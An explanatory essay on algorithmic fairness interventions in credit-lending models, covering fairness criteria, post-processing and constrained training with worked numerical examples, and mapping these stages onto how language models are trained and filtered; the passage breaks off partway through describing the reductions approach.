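# Pre-, in- and post-processing fairness interventions and their lessons for AI alignment

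## Fairness criteria, stages of intervention and their counterparts in language models

Fairness interventions are changes to a predictive model, or to the data and decisions around it, made so that the model treats groups of people more equally. Research on them developed around models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or early release from prison. Researchers usually sort the interventions by when they happen. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training objective or algorithm so that the model meets a fairness constraint. Post-processing changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it.

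A bank uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and lends to everyone above a cutoff. An auditor later checks credit records to see who went on to pay their debts, and finds that the model had approved 80 percent of the reliable payers in one group and only 60 percent in another. An engineer asked to fix this could give more weight to good borrowers from the second group in the old loan data. She could retrain the model with a penalty that grows with the gap between the two approval rates. Or she could leave the model as it is and change which scores lead to a loan, perhaps with a different cutoff for each group.

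Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, face a similar choice. An alignment intervention is a step meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, and developers can intervene in the data, in the training or around the finished model. At which stage should engineers make a correction, and can we learn anything about alignment from the answer for fairness?

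### Measuring the gap

In the fairness literature's notation for the bank's problem, A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination. Y is the outcome, 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The score R is the model's estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The decision Ŷ is 1 (a loan) when R is above a threshold t, and 0 (no loan) otherwise. "Positive" here means the good outcome, but many default-prediction models treat default as the positive class. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that this swaps the meaning of the error rates and often causes confusion.

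These invented counts fit the bank's case:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 700 | 500 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 | 300 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 300 | 500 |
| Would default, and approved | 90 | 100 |
| All approved | 650 | 400 |

The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of a group that would repay, which is 70 percent in group 0 and 50 percent in group 1. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share who get the loan among those who would repay, which is 80 percent (560/700) in group 0 and 60 percent (300/500) in group 1. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share who get the loan among those who would default, which is 30 percent in group 0 and 20 percent in group 1.

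Three criteria compare these numbers across groups:

- **Demographic parity** asks for equal rates of positive decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The bank approves 65 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, so it fails.
- **Equal opportunity** asks for equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). The bank fails by 20 points.
- **Equalized odds** asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The bank fails on both counts.

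In practice engineers usually allow some slack, and accept a gap smaller than a chosen ε.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was the wrong requirement. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 700 people in group 0 and 500 in group 1, which would violate demographic parity. To match group 0's current 65 percent approval rate, the bank would have to approve 650 people in group 1, where only 500 would repay, so at least 150 of the loans would go bad. Demographic parity also does not restrict which members of a group get loans. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. The randomly chosen borrowers would then default more often, and their group would acquire a bad record because of the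 lender's carelessness.

There is still a case for demographic parity, which some supporters defend on the grounds that all groups have an equal claim to the resource, whatever the records show. Equalized odds treats the outcome variable Y as the measure of who deserves approval, so if past injustice shaped Y, the criterion passes that injustice on. *Classification* accepts this objection but notes that it applies equally to training any model on such a Y. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust Y.

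The two newer criteria, equal opportunity and equalized odds, differ in whether they constrain approvals of defaulters. Suppose the bank raises approvals in group 1 until 400 of the 500 good borrowers get loans. This satisfies equal opportunity, no matter how many defaulters the bank also approves. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the bank would have to approve 150 of group 1's 500 defaulters to match group 0's rate. Group 1's overall approval rate would then be 55 percent, still below group 0's 65 percent. When base rates differ, no useful model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

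The pattern in the imaginary bank example also appears in real credit data. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, defining default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans. Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people when that cutoff was applied to everyone. The scores also predicted default more accurately for white people than for any other group.

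An auditor can check all three criteria from counts like those in the table, without access to the model's inner workings. But these checks can miss differences that matter for fairness, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two constructed cases. In the first, the best score combines a sound predictor of repayment with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, the score is simply wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Most people would judge these cases differently, but the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is identical in both, so no test based on those quantities can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommended using their criteria to find problems that deserve investigation, and warned against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

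### Why deleting the attribute fails

Removing A from the data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, seldom prevents discrimination because other features carry the same information. This is known as redundant encoding. The Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* gives the example of ZIP code, which often tracks race closely in the United States.

Features can together reveal a person's group even when each is only a weak clue. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female. That correlation was far too weak to identify anyone's sex, but a whole browsing history can contain enough such clues to do so. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and features follow a normal curve, vary independently within each group, and have group averages only 0.2 standard deviations apart. The best guess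 of a person's group from n such features is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives 54 percent accuracy, a hundred give 84 percent, and four hundred give 98 percent. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly, but large datasets have many features.

A model can learn to infer an applicant's race without being instructed to, even after race is deleted from its inputs. Training rewards accurate prediction of repayment, so if race helped with that before the deletion, training will find a combination of the remaining features that predicts repayment equally well. The new model can be practically the same as the old one. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that when other features redundantly encode race, a race-blind lending rule becomes the rule an unconstrained profit-maximizer would have chosen.

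Sometimes the designers have picked a few features with no such overlap, and then deleting A does remove the information. Even then, deletion can do harm. The right medication sometimes depends on race for legitimate reasons, where race correlates with an underlying cause, and a model without that information may prescribe worse. Also, a bank that deletes A from its files altogether can no longer fill in the table above, so it cannot find out whether a gap exists.

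### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Since deletion fails, engineers have to intervene more deliberately, and their options depend partly on what they can access. Pre-processing needs the training data but not the model, as *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) points out, while in-processing needs control of training. Post-processing needs only the model's outputs and some record of groups and outcomes to set the correction. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of this three-way division to the practical constraints of data availability, retraining costs and regulation.

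Each stage has a standard advantage and drawback, which Ferrara (2026) describes roughly as follows in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Pre-processing works with almost any learning algorithm, but correcting the data may destroy legitimately useful patterns. In-processing typically achieves the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but each method is tied to particular kinds of model. Post-processing suits a system that is already in use and that nobody wants to retrain, though adjusting the outputs can make the predictions worse. In-processing was the most common approach among the 341 publications in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), with 212 using it, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. Some publications were counted more than once.

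The boundaries between these stages are blurry. The online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* places data resampling somewhere between pre-processing and constrained training. It also counts directly editing a finished model's parameters, such as regression coefficients, as post-processing. Other researchers put methods that need some knowledge of the classifier's internals into a subgroup called intra-processing. These distinctions matter little for a small lending model, but they matter more for language models because developers keep changing the parameters long after the model first works.

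### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers set the weights in stages. Few companies publish the details, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions for a whole family of models in a project led by the Allen Institute for AI.

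Pretraining is the first and largest stage. It adjusts the model's weights on general text to better predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining continues on selected documents, which for Olmo 3 were 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A short further stage trained the models to handle long documents.

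The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers of Olmo 3 first trained the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For the model with 32 billion weights, everything before post-training took about 47 days on the group's cluster, including about a day and a half of midtraining, and post-training took about nine days.

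Some developers then add an output filter, a separate program that checks a model's answer and can block it. Safeguards can change a model's performance substantially without further training. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described two models with the same weights: Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which it released generally with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's system card, the two score about equally except where Fable 5's safety classifiers trigger, where its scores drop to around those of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

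### A working map

Set side by side, the two pipelines line up roughly like this:

| Stage in fairness research | In the lending model | Nearest step in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweight or rebalance the loan files | Select or filter the training documents |
| In-processing | Retrain with a fairness penalty | Post-training and, less clearly, midtraining |
| Post-processing | Change which scores lead to a loan | Output filter |

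The term "post-training" in the middle row is easy to confuse with post-processing, which happens after all training is finished and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a bank that moves its cutoff keeps the same model and can easily move the cutoff back. Post-training only follows pretraining, and when it uses reinforcement learning, it is a form of in-processing because it changes the model's weights under a new objective.

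Midtraining doesn't fit neatly into the pre-, in- and post-processing categories. Developers intervene by choosing or writing documents, as in pre-processing, but the model has already been pretrained, and its weights change again as it trains on them. The training procedure often changes too. *ReMiT* (2026) describes midtraining as a shift to better documents combined with a rapid fall in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. The term has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies its own definition: any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on specialized text mixed with general text. Some of that text resembles post-training material. Ettinger and colleagues, for example,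 included instructions and worked reasoning in their midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training.

Work on social bias has already applied the fairness stages to language models. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) divides the methods into four groups. Pre-processing changes the data or the prompts, and in-training methods change the training procedure and act through updates to the weights. Intra-processing changes how a trained model generates text, for example by shifting the probabilities of particular words, and post-processing rewrites the text afterwards. Later surveys of bias do not agree on how to group the methods, and a grouping made for bias may not hold for alignment.

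In counterfactual data augmentation, engineers copy training sentences with "he" and "she" swapped and train the model on both versions. The 2023 survey classifies this as pre-processing. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists it under post-training, since engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on the altered sentences. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has only two headings, training and post-processing, and puts data augmentation under training. The method is the same in every case, so a stage label on a language-model result means little unless the reader knows which weights changed and when.

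## The case for correcting a model's outputs

Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, so they cannot retrain the model and may never see its formula. But they can look up how past applicants scored and whether they repaid, and if they also know each applicant's group, they can measure the gaps between groups. Hardt and colleagues showed that the same information is enough to close those gaps by changing only the decision rule.

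Correcting a model's outputs is appealing partly because training pipelines are often complicated, and a fairness constraint would complicate them further. A correction after training avoids this, and the bank can set it from aggregate statistics. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, the bank needs only eight numbers: the shares of people with each combination of group, decision and outcome. It could add a little noise to those numbers to protect borrowers' privacy. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalizing error rates.

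Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the score is the best possible, no other method can produce better fair decisions from the same data. They argued, too, that their criteria would give a bank more reason to improve its predictions for the groups it predicts badly.

### Which error rates the bank can reach

Suppose the bank has only the model's verdict on each applicant, approve or refuse, and no score. For each group a, the bank can choose p, the probability of lending to someone the model approved, and q, the probability of lending to someone the model refused. The group's new error rates are then:

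new false positive rate = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

new true positive rate = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

Here FPR and TPR are the model's false and true positive rates for that group. On a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical, rules based only on the verdict, the group and chance can reach every point in a four-sided figure and none outside it. The figure's corners are (0, 0), where the bank lends to nobody; (1, 1), where it lends to everybody; the model's own point; and the point the bank would reach by reversing every verdict.

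Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both figures. Equal opportunity requires only that they be at the same height. The bank chooses the four probabilities (a p and a q for each group) that meet the requirement with the lowest expected cost of errors. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly, because the error rates, and so the expected cost, are linear in those probabilities.

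Suppose there are two groups of 2,800 applicants, and half of each group would repay. The model's false and true positive rates are (0.1, 0.8) for group 0 and (0.2, 0.6) for group 1, so it misclassifies 15 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

The best common point for equalized odds is (0.2, 0.6), where group 1 already is. No rule derived from this model makes fewer mistakes on group 1, and the bank can bring group 0 to the same point by solving

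0.1p + 0.9q = 0.2

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6

which gives p = 5/7 and q = 1/7. In group 0, the bank keeps a random five-sevenths of the model's approvals and lends to a random seventh of the people the model refused. For equal opportunity, it keeps three-quarters of group 0's approvals at random and overturns none of the refusals.

| | Group 0, original model | Group 0, equalized odds | Group 0, equal opportunity | Group 1, all three cases |
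|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of 1,400 who would repay | 1,120 | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| Approved, of 1,400 who would default | 140 | 280 | 105 | 280 |
| Error rate in the group | 15% | 30% | 23.75% | 30% |
| Average error, both groups | 22.5% | 30% | 26.9% | |

Equalized odds doubles group 0's error rate without helping group 1. The documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source library that implements the method, calls this levelling down. People disagree about whether it is a serious objection.

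Equal opportunity adds less error because it lets the bank keep using its better knowledge of group 0's defaulters. The bank could also meet it by levelling up. If it lent to half of the people the model refused in group 1, that group's true positive rate would rise to 0.8, its false positive rate would triple to 0.6, and the average error would be 27.5 percent, slightly worse than the 26.9 percent from levelling down. Levelling up would be better if the bank considered refusing a good borrower at least 7 percent worse than making a bad loan, but lenders usually consider the bad loan worse.

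Accepting a small gap between groups can also reduce the loss of accuracy. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, replaced the requirement of exact equality with a penalty on the gap. In tests that predicted income from US census data, with sex as the protected attribute, their corrected classifiers stayed close to the accuracy of the uncorrected models, while the method requiring exact equality lost considerably more.

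### Who pays for poor predictions

The same example illustrates the economic argument. Suppose the bank could buy data that would make the model as accurate for group 1 as it is for group 0. Without a fairness constraint, the purchase would cut the average error from 22.5 to 15 percent. Under equalized odds, it would cut the error from 30 to 15 percent, which is twice the reduction.

The difference is larger when the poorly predicted group is a minority. If group 1 made up a tenth of applicants, better data about it would reduce an unconstrained bank's average error by only 1.5 points, and the bank might not collect it. Under equalized odds the gain would still be 15 points, because the bank has to match its error rates for everyone else to those for the small group. Equal opportunity provides a weaker incentive of the same kind. When a score separates good and bad borrowers poorly in some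 group, the bank has to accept more defaulters in that group to reach the required true positive rate, and it loses money on them. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their criteria shift the burden of uncertainty from applicants, who cannot improve the model, to the company, which can.

This is a good argument, but some of the burden still falls on applicants. In the example, 280 fewer reliable payers in group 0 get loans, and these applicants cannot improve the model. The incentive also depends on better data being available. The textbook chapter *Classification* argues that if a group's error rates cannot be reduced, the question becomes whether anyone should use machine learning for that decision.

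### Thresholds and coin flips

A score gives the bank more options than a yes-or-no prediction. Each cutoff produces a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and lowering the cutoff from its highest value to its lowest traces the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A more predictive score has a higher curve. The bank can reach any point on a group's curve with a single cutoff, and any point between the curve and the diagonal by choosing at random between cutoffs.

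To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank picks a true positive rate and finds the cutoff that produces it in each group. If the score varies continuously, such a cutoff always exists, so the bank never has to randomize. It only has to find the most profitable true positive rate. This search is easy because the cost is a convex function of that rate, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The earlier example needed randomization even for equal opportunity because a yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate cutoffs.

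Equalized odds is harder because the groups must share a point, and their curves may not meet anywhere useful. With more than two groups, the curves are very unlikely to all cross at one point. The bank must then choose a point on or under every curve. For a group whose curve passes above that point, the bank must make worse decisions than the score allows. Hardt and colleagues did this by using two cutoffs for the group. The bank refuses applicants below the lower cutoff, lends to those above the upper one, and lends to anyone in between with a fixed probability.

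In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) worked out what this does to individuals, using the same credit data as Hardt and colleagues with scores rescaled to a 0–100 range. In their two-group solution, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2 percent chance, which no white applicant has.

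Small and colleagues replaced the flat probability with a curve that rises smoothly between the two cutoffs. The applicant with a score of 49.5 was then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the gap between groups stayed close to zero. A bank can therefore avoid the worst of these anomalies, which come from one way of randomizing. Some randomness is unavoidable, so two applicants with the same score and group can still get different answers.

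The amount of randomness needed can vary widely, as an example in Fairlearn's documentation shows. The example uses hospital records to predict whether patients will be readmitted. To equalize true positive rates between men and women, the software needs almost no randomness for men and flags practically all of those who score above 0.104. It flags all women who score above 0.110, and flags those between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of about 37 percent. Equalized odds across racial groups requires much more randomness. The software ignores the scores of a randomly chosen 44.5 percent of Asian patients and flags each of them with a probability of 51.1 percent. It also ignores the scores of 31 percent of Hispanic patients and 7 percent of white patients. Asian patients get the most noise because the model predicts their readmissions best. Fairlearn's documentation warns that such randomness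 is unacceptable in some applications.

### Why a good score is enough

Let X stand for everything the bank knows about an applicant apart from group. The ideal score is the true probability of repayment given all of that information and the group:

R* = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

Statisticians call this score Bayes optimal because no other score computed from the same information predicts Y better. Hardt and colleagues proved that the best possible fair decisions need only R* and A, so a rule that uses the applicant's whole file cannot do better. The result covers equalized odds, equal opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on the decisions, outcomes and groups.

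The proof replaces any fair rule that reads an applicant's whole file with one that uses only her ideal score and group. When an applicant arrives, the new rule draws at random the file of someone with the same ideal score and group, and applies the old rule to that file. Everyone with an ideal score of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of repaying, whatever else is in their file, so swapping files does not change how often good and bad borrowers in each group are approved. The new rule is therefore exactly as fair as the old one and costs the lender the same.

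Real scores are not ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using an imperfect one. For each group and outcome, compare the share of people above a cutoff under the real score with the share above the same cutoff under the ideal score. Let d be the largest such difference at any cutoff. If the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1, then

loss of the corrected decisions ≤ loss of the best fair decisions + 2√2 × d

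The best fair decisions correspond to one point on the plot of error rates. If the bank applies the ideal score's cutoffs to its real score, each group's point is within d of that best point along each axis, and so within √2 × d in a straight line. The two groups' points may differ, which would violate equalized odds. But by randomizing, the bank can move one group's point along a line toward "lend to nobody" and the other's along a line toward "lend to everybody". Those lines cross at a point both groups can reach, at most 2d from the best one. Moving a given distance on the plot changes the loss by at most √2 times that distance, which gives the bound.

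The guarantee is loose. When d is 0.01, the extra error can be as high as 2.8 percentage points, and when d is 0.1 it can reach 28 points, which is almost no guarantee. A bank also cannot calculate d, because it does not know the ideal score. The theorem is more useful for explaining when post-processing should work. *Classification* reports the conventional wisdom that some models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, often come close to the ideal score on tables with many more rows than columns. If so, adjusting the cutoffs is close to the best anyone can do. Cruz and Hardt later tested this prediction in a large benchmark. The theorem gives no such assurance for a worse score, and Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which correcting the outputs does far worse than constraining the training.

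The ideal score also depends on the group. A lender that trains its score without race is approximating a different score, unless the other features reveal race.

Later work has made the form of the best rule more explicit. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) collects the formulas for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. If the ideal score varies continuously, the most accurate fair rule for each is a separate cutoff for each group. For demographic parity, the cutoff is

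1/2 + s / (2 × P(A = 1)) in group 1

1/2 − s / (2 × P(A = 0)) in group 0

where s is a single number, positive or negative, that the engineer sets to close the gap. If group 1 is a fifth of the population, its cutoff moves four times as far from 1/2 as group 0's, because changing the approval rate of a small group by one point affects fewer people. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to estimate the highest accuracy that any model could reach at a given level of fairness.

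### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 2003 TransUnion credit scores for four racial groups. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 18 percent of its borrowers default on at least one account, which is the default rate at the common cutoff score of 620. This lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. The researchers then calculated the most profitable policy under each constraint.

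| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2 percent of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it required the lender to classify every group as poorly as the one its score predicted worst. Equalized odds also made lending more conservative, so reliable payers in all four groups found it slightly harder to get a loan. Demographic parity reversed the original disadvantage, so black people who would have repaid could get loans more easily than others. When *Classification* repeated the exercise with bad loans costing six times what good ones earn, demographic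 parity gave black applicants a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants.

The profit figures depend on a simplified lender and on imperfect data. At a score of 620, the 18 percent rate of default on any account corresponds to a rate of roughly 2 percent on individual new loans. The data came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and about a fifth of the 301,536 people in its sample had no score. *Classification* counts 174,047 with both a score and an outcome, 133,165 of them white. Race came from Social Security applications, which before 1981 offered only "white", "black" and "other". The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to predict how many of the earlier applicants would have chosen one of the later categories.

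The study also compared fairness criteria rather than stages of intervention. Nobody outside the company could retrain the TransUnion score, so the results don't show whether a lender would have kept more of its profit by building fairness into the training. *Classification* notes that the estimated losses may be too pessimistic for this reason.

### What the method demands in use

Correcting a model's outputs does not improve a bad score. In the worked example, the best decisions that equalized odds allows with that model are still wrong 30 percent of the time. Hardt and colleagues advised decision makers to invest in better features and more data first, and to apply the correction only when that is no longer possible. Like the criteria it enforces, the correction takes no account of why a gap exists.

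The bank also needs reliable data on outcomes, including for people it would normally refuse. If it sees repayments only from its own borrowers, it does not know how many rejected applicants would have repaid, so it cannot calculate a true positive rate. The Federal Reserve's data partly avoided this problem because it included each person's record with any lender.

The most awkward requirement is the group label, which the method needs once to set the rule and again for every new applicant, because the rule differs by group. Using the label this way may be unlawful, and even where it is lawful, the bank may not have the label. According to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a US bank regulator's guide to the law of that name, creditors generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions that include data collection for monitoring and self-testing. The lender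 in the credit-score study would therefore usually lack the information it needs to apply its own cutoffs. Hospitals are more likely to have the label on file, and *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* applies group-specific cutoffs to a model that predicts which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction.

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, showed that when group labels are inaccurate, decisions can satisfy equalized odds for the recorded groups and still violate it for the real ones. Suppose the bank in the worked example has the wrong group on file for a random fifth of applicants and corrects its decisions using those records. Its audit will show a true positive rate of 64 percent and a false positive rate of 18 percent in both recorded groups. In the real groups, however, 69.5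 percent of group 0's reliable payers get loans, compared with 58.5 percent of group 1's. An 11-point gap remains, and group 1's reliable payers are slightly less likely to get loans than before the correction, when 60 percent did.

Mozannar and colleagues found a way around this when the bank knows how often group labels are wrong. In their scheme, each person reports their group through a randomizing procedure that sometimes gives a false answer, so the bank never learns anyone's group for certain. Because the bank knows how often the answers are false, it can calculate the real groups' error rates and use them to set its correction. With ordinary clerical errors, it would first have to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

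Another option is to estimate the label at decision time. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives a rule that adjusts each person's cutoff according to the probability that they belong to each group, given their other features. The bank could then avoid asking applicants about their race, but it would need a second model to estimate it.

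## The case for constraining the training

A bank that corrects only a model's outputs can use only the information those outputs still contain. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed that training for accuracy alone can discard information needed for a fair decision. Correcting the outputs later cannot restore that information, so they argued that the fairness requirement has to be part of the training.

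### An accurate model beyond repair

Their counterexample has only two inputs, the applicant's group A and one other feature X, which could be a good or bad payment record. Half of all applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome 90 percent of the time and the payment record matches it 80 percent of the time. The record is equally reliable in both groups, for good borrowers and for defaulters. Among 1,000 applicants, the numbers are:

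| Group | Payment record | Applicants | Would repay | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Bad | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Good | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 0 | Bad | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

A model trained only to minimize mistakes approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above one half. It therefore approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, regardless of their payment records. It wrongly approves every defaulter in group 1 and wrongly refuses every reliable payer in group 0, for a total of 100 mistakes, or 10 percent of people.

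Suppose the bank now adjusts these verdicts to satisfy equalized odds. Everyone in a group has the same verdict, so a rule based on verdict and group can only lend at random within each group. Each group's true positive rate then equals its false positive rate, and to satisfy equalized odds the bank must give all 1,000 applicants the same chance of a loan. Half of its decisions will be wrong. A bank that looked only at payment records would also satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, but only 20 percent of its decisions would be wrong.

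The difference can be even larger. In the general version, A is wrong with probability ε and X with probability 2ε, for any ε below 1/4. When ε is 0.01, the fair rule errs 2 percent of the time and the corrected model still errs 50 percent.

This case is extreme because group membership predicts repayment better than anything else the bank knows. Deleting A would also solve the problem here, since the payment record gives no further information about a person's group once the outcome is known. Real features usually do, and a model could come to rely on a strong proxy for A in the same way.

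### What a score preserves

The correction failed because the model output only a yes or a no. If it had output the probabilities in the table, the bank could have used a cutoff of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. It would then have lent to exactly the people with good payment records and returned to 20 percent error, as Hardt and colleagues' theorem about the ideal score predicts. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) therefore treated the counterexample as a reason to correct scores instead of decisions.

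The training objective partly determines whether a model preserves the probabilities. Squared error is lowest on average when a model outputs the true probability, so a flexible model trained to minimize it will preserve them. The hinge loss, which engineers use to train classifiers called support vector machines, is lowest when the model outputs only the predicted class. Woodworth and colleagues showed that correcting a model after hinge-loss training fails, as it does after training to minimize the number of mistakes.

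In their second example, correction fails even with squared error because the model is restricted. Suppose the score must have the form w₁X + w₂A + b, and the sizes of the two weights may add up to at most 0.3. Engineers use limits like this to stop a model from fitting noise in a small dataset. Since A is the slightly better predictor, training gives it the full weight of 0.3 and produces the score 0.3A + 0.35. Everyone in group 1 gets 0.65 and everyone in group 0 gets 0.35, so no cutoff can separate good borrowers from bad ones within a group. The best fair correction is a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. The score 0.3X + 0.35 obeys the same limit, is fair, and has a squared error of about 0.18. Correction fails in the same way if the model may use only one feature.

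This example is harder to dismiss, because every real model has some restriction. Globus-Harris and colleagues asked how good a score has to be for late correction to work. Their answer is multicalibration, which means that the average outcome among people with a given score matches that score, overall, within every relevant group, and among the people each candidate model would approve. The restricted score fails this test. Of the people in group 1 with a score of 0.65, 90 percent repay, and among those with good payment records 97 percent do. Fixing these mismatches would require the score to distinguish good records from bad ones.

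They proved that a score with this property can be corrected later to be about as accurate as the best fair model in the restricted class. Learning such a score takes roughly as much data and computation as solving one fair training problem, but the bank can then reuse it for many fairness requirements. This result supports late correction, but Woodworth and colleagues are still partly right, because the bank has to train for something more than accuracy, even if it is not a fairness constraint.

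### Constraining first, then correcting

Woodworth and colleagues still correct the model after constraining its training. Their procedure splits the training data in two. On one half, the engineer finds the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays below a small tolerance. On the other half, she applies a correction like Hardt and colleagues' to reduce the remaining gap.

Constrained training alone is not enough because a flexible class of models contains some that look fair on the training data by luck. The more complex the class, the larger the gap that can reappear among new applicants. Because the correction sets only four probabilities, it is less likely to look fair by luck, and the amount of data it needs does not depend on the model's complexity. That amount depends on how rare the rarest combination of group and outcome is, and halving the procedure's guaranteed limit on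 the gap takes about four times as much data.

Correction also adds little error when the model is already nearly fair. If the true and false positive rates each differ by at most α between groups, closing both gaps completely adds at most α to the error. The bank can move both groups to the lower true positive rate and the higher false positive rate, which changes no rate by more than α. A model with 20 percent error and gaps of at most 3 points would end with at most 23 percent error. In the counterexample α is 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on the error.

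The procedure is a statistical ideal that can't be run on most problems, because finding the most accurate model under the constraint is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models. Woodworth and colleagues proved that even for linear models with hinge loss, the task takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming certain logic problems are hard. They therefore proposed a weaker criterion that compares correlations instead of full error rates. For linear models trained on squared error with no limit on the weights, they found that correcting the model after training meets this criterion with no extra loss of accuracy. Their case against correcting models after training therefore depends on the criterion and on the restrictions placed on the model.

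### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a practical way to constrain training with ordinary learning software. They let the bank choose a lottery Q over models, which draws one model at random for each decision. The goal is to minimize the error of Q while keeping each gap below a limit. They combined the two aims in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

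L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − limitₖ)

Each gap compares a group's rate with the overall rate, and each λₖ is a multiplier that sets the price of violating one constraint. The method treats this as a game in which a learner tries to make L small and an opponent, who controls the multipliers, tries to make it large. It proceeds as follows:

1. The upward and downward prices start out equal and cancel, so the learner trains an ordinary model.
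2. The software measures the gaps and raises the multipliers on the constraints that the model violates, within a fixed total B.
3. It converts the multipliers into costs for each training example, and the learner trains a new model to minimize total cost.
4. The rounds continue until neither side could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its strategy. The result is a lottery over all the models trained so far.

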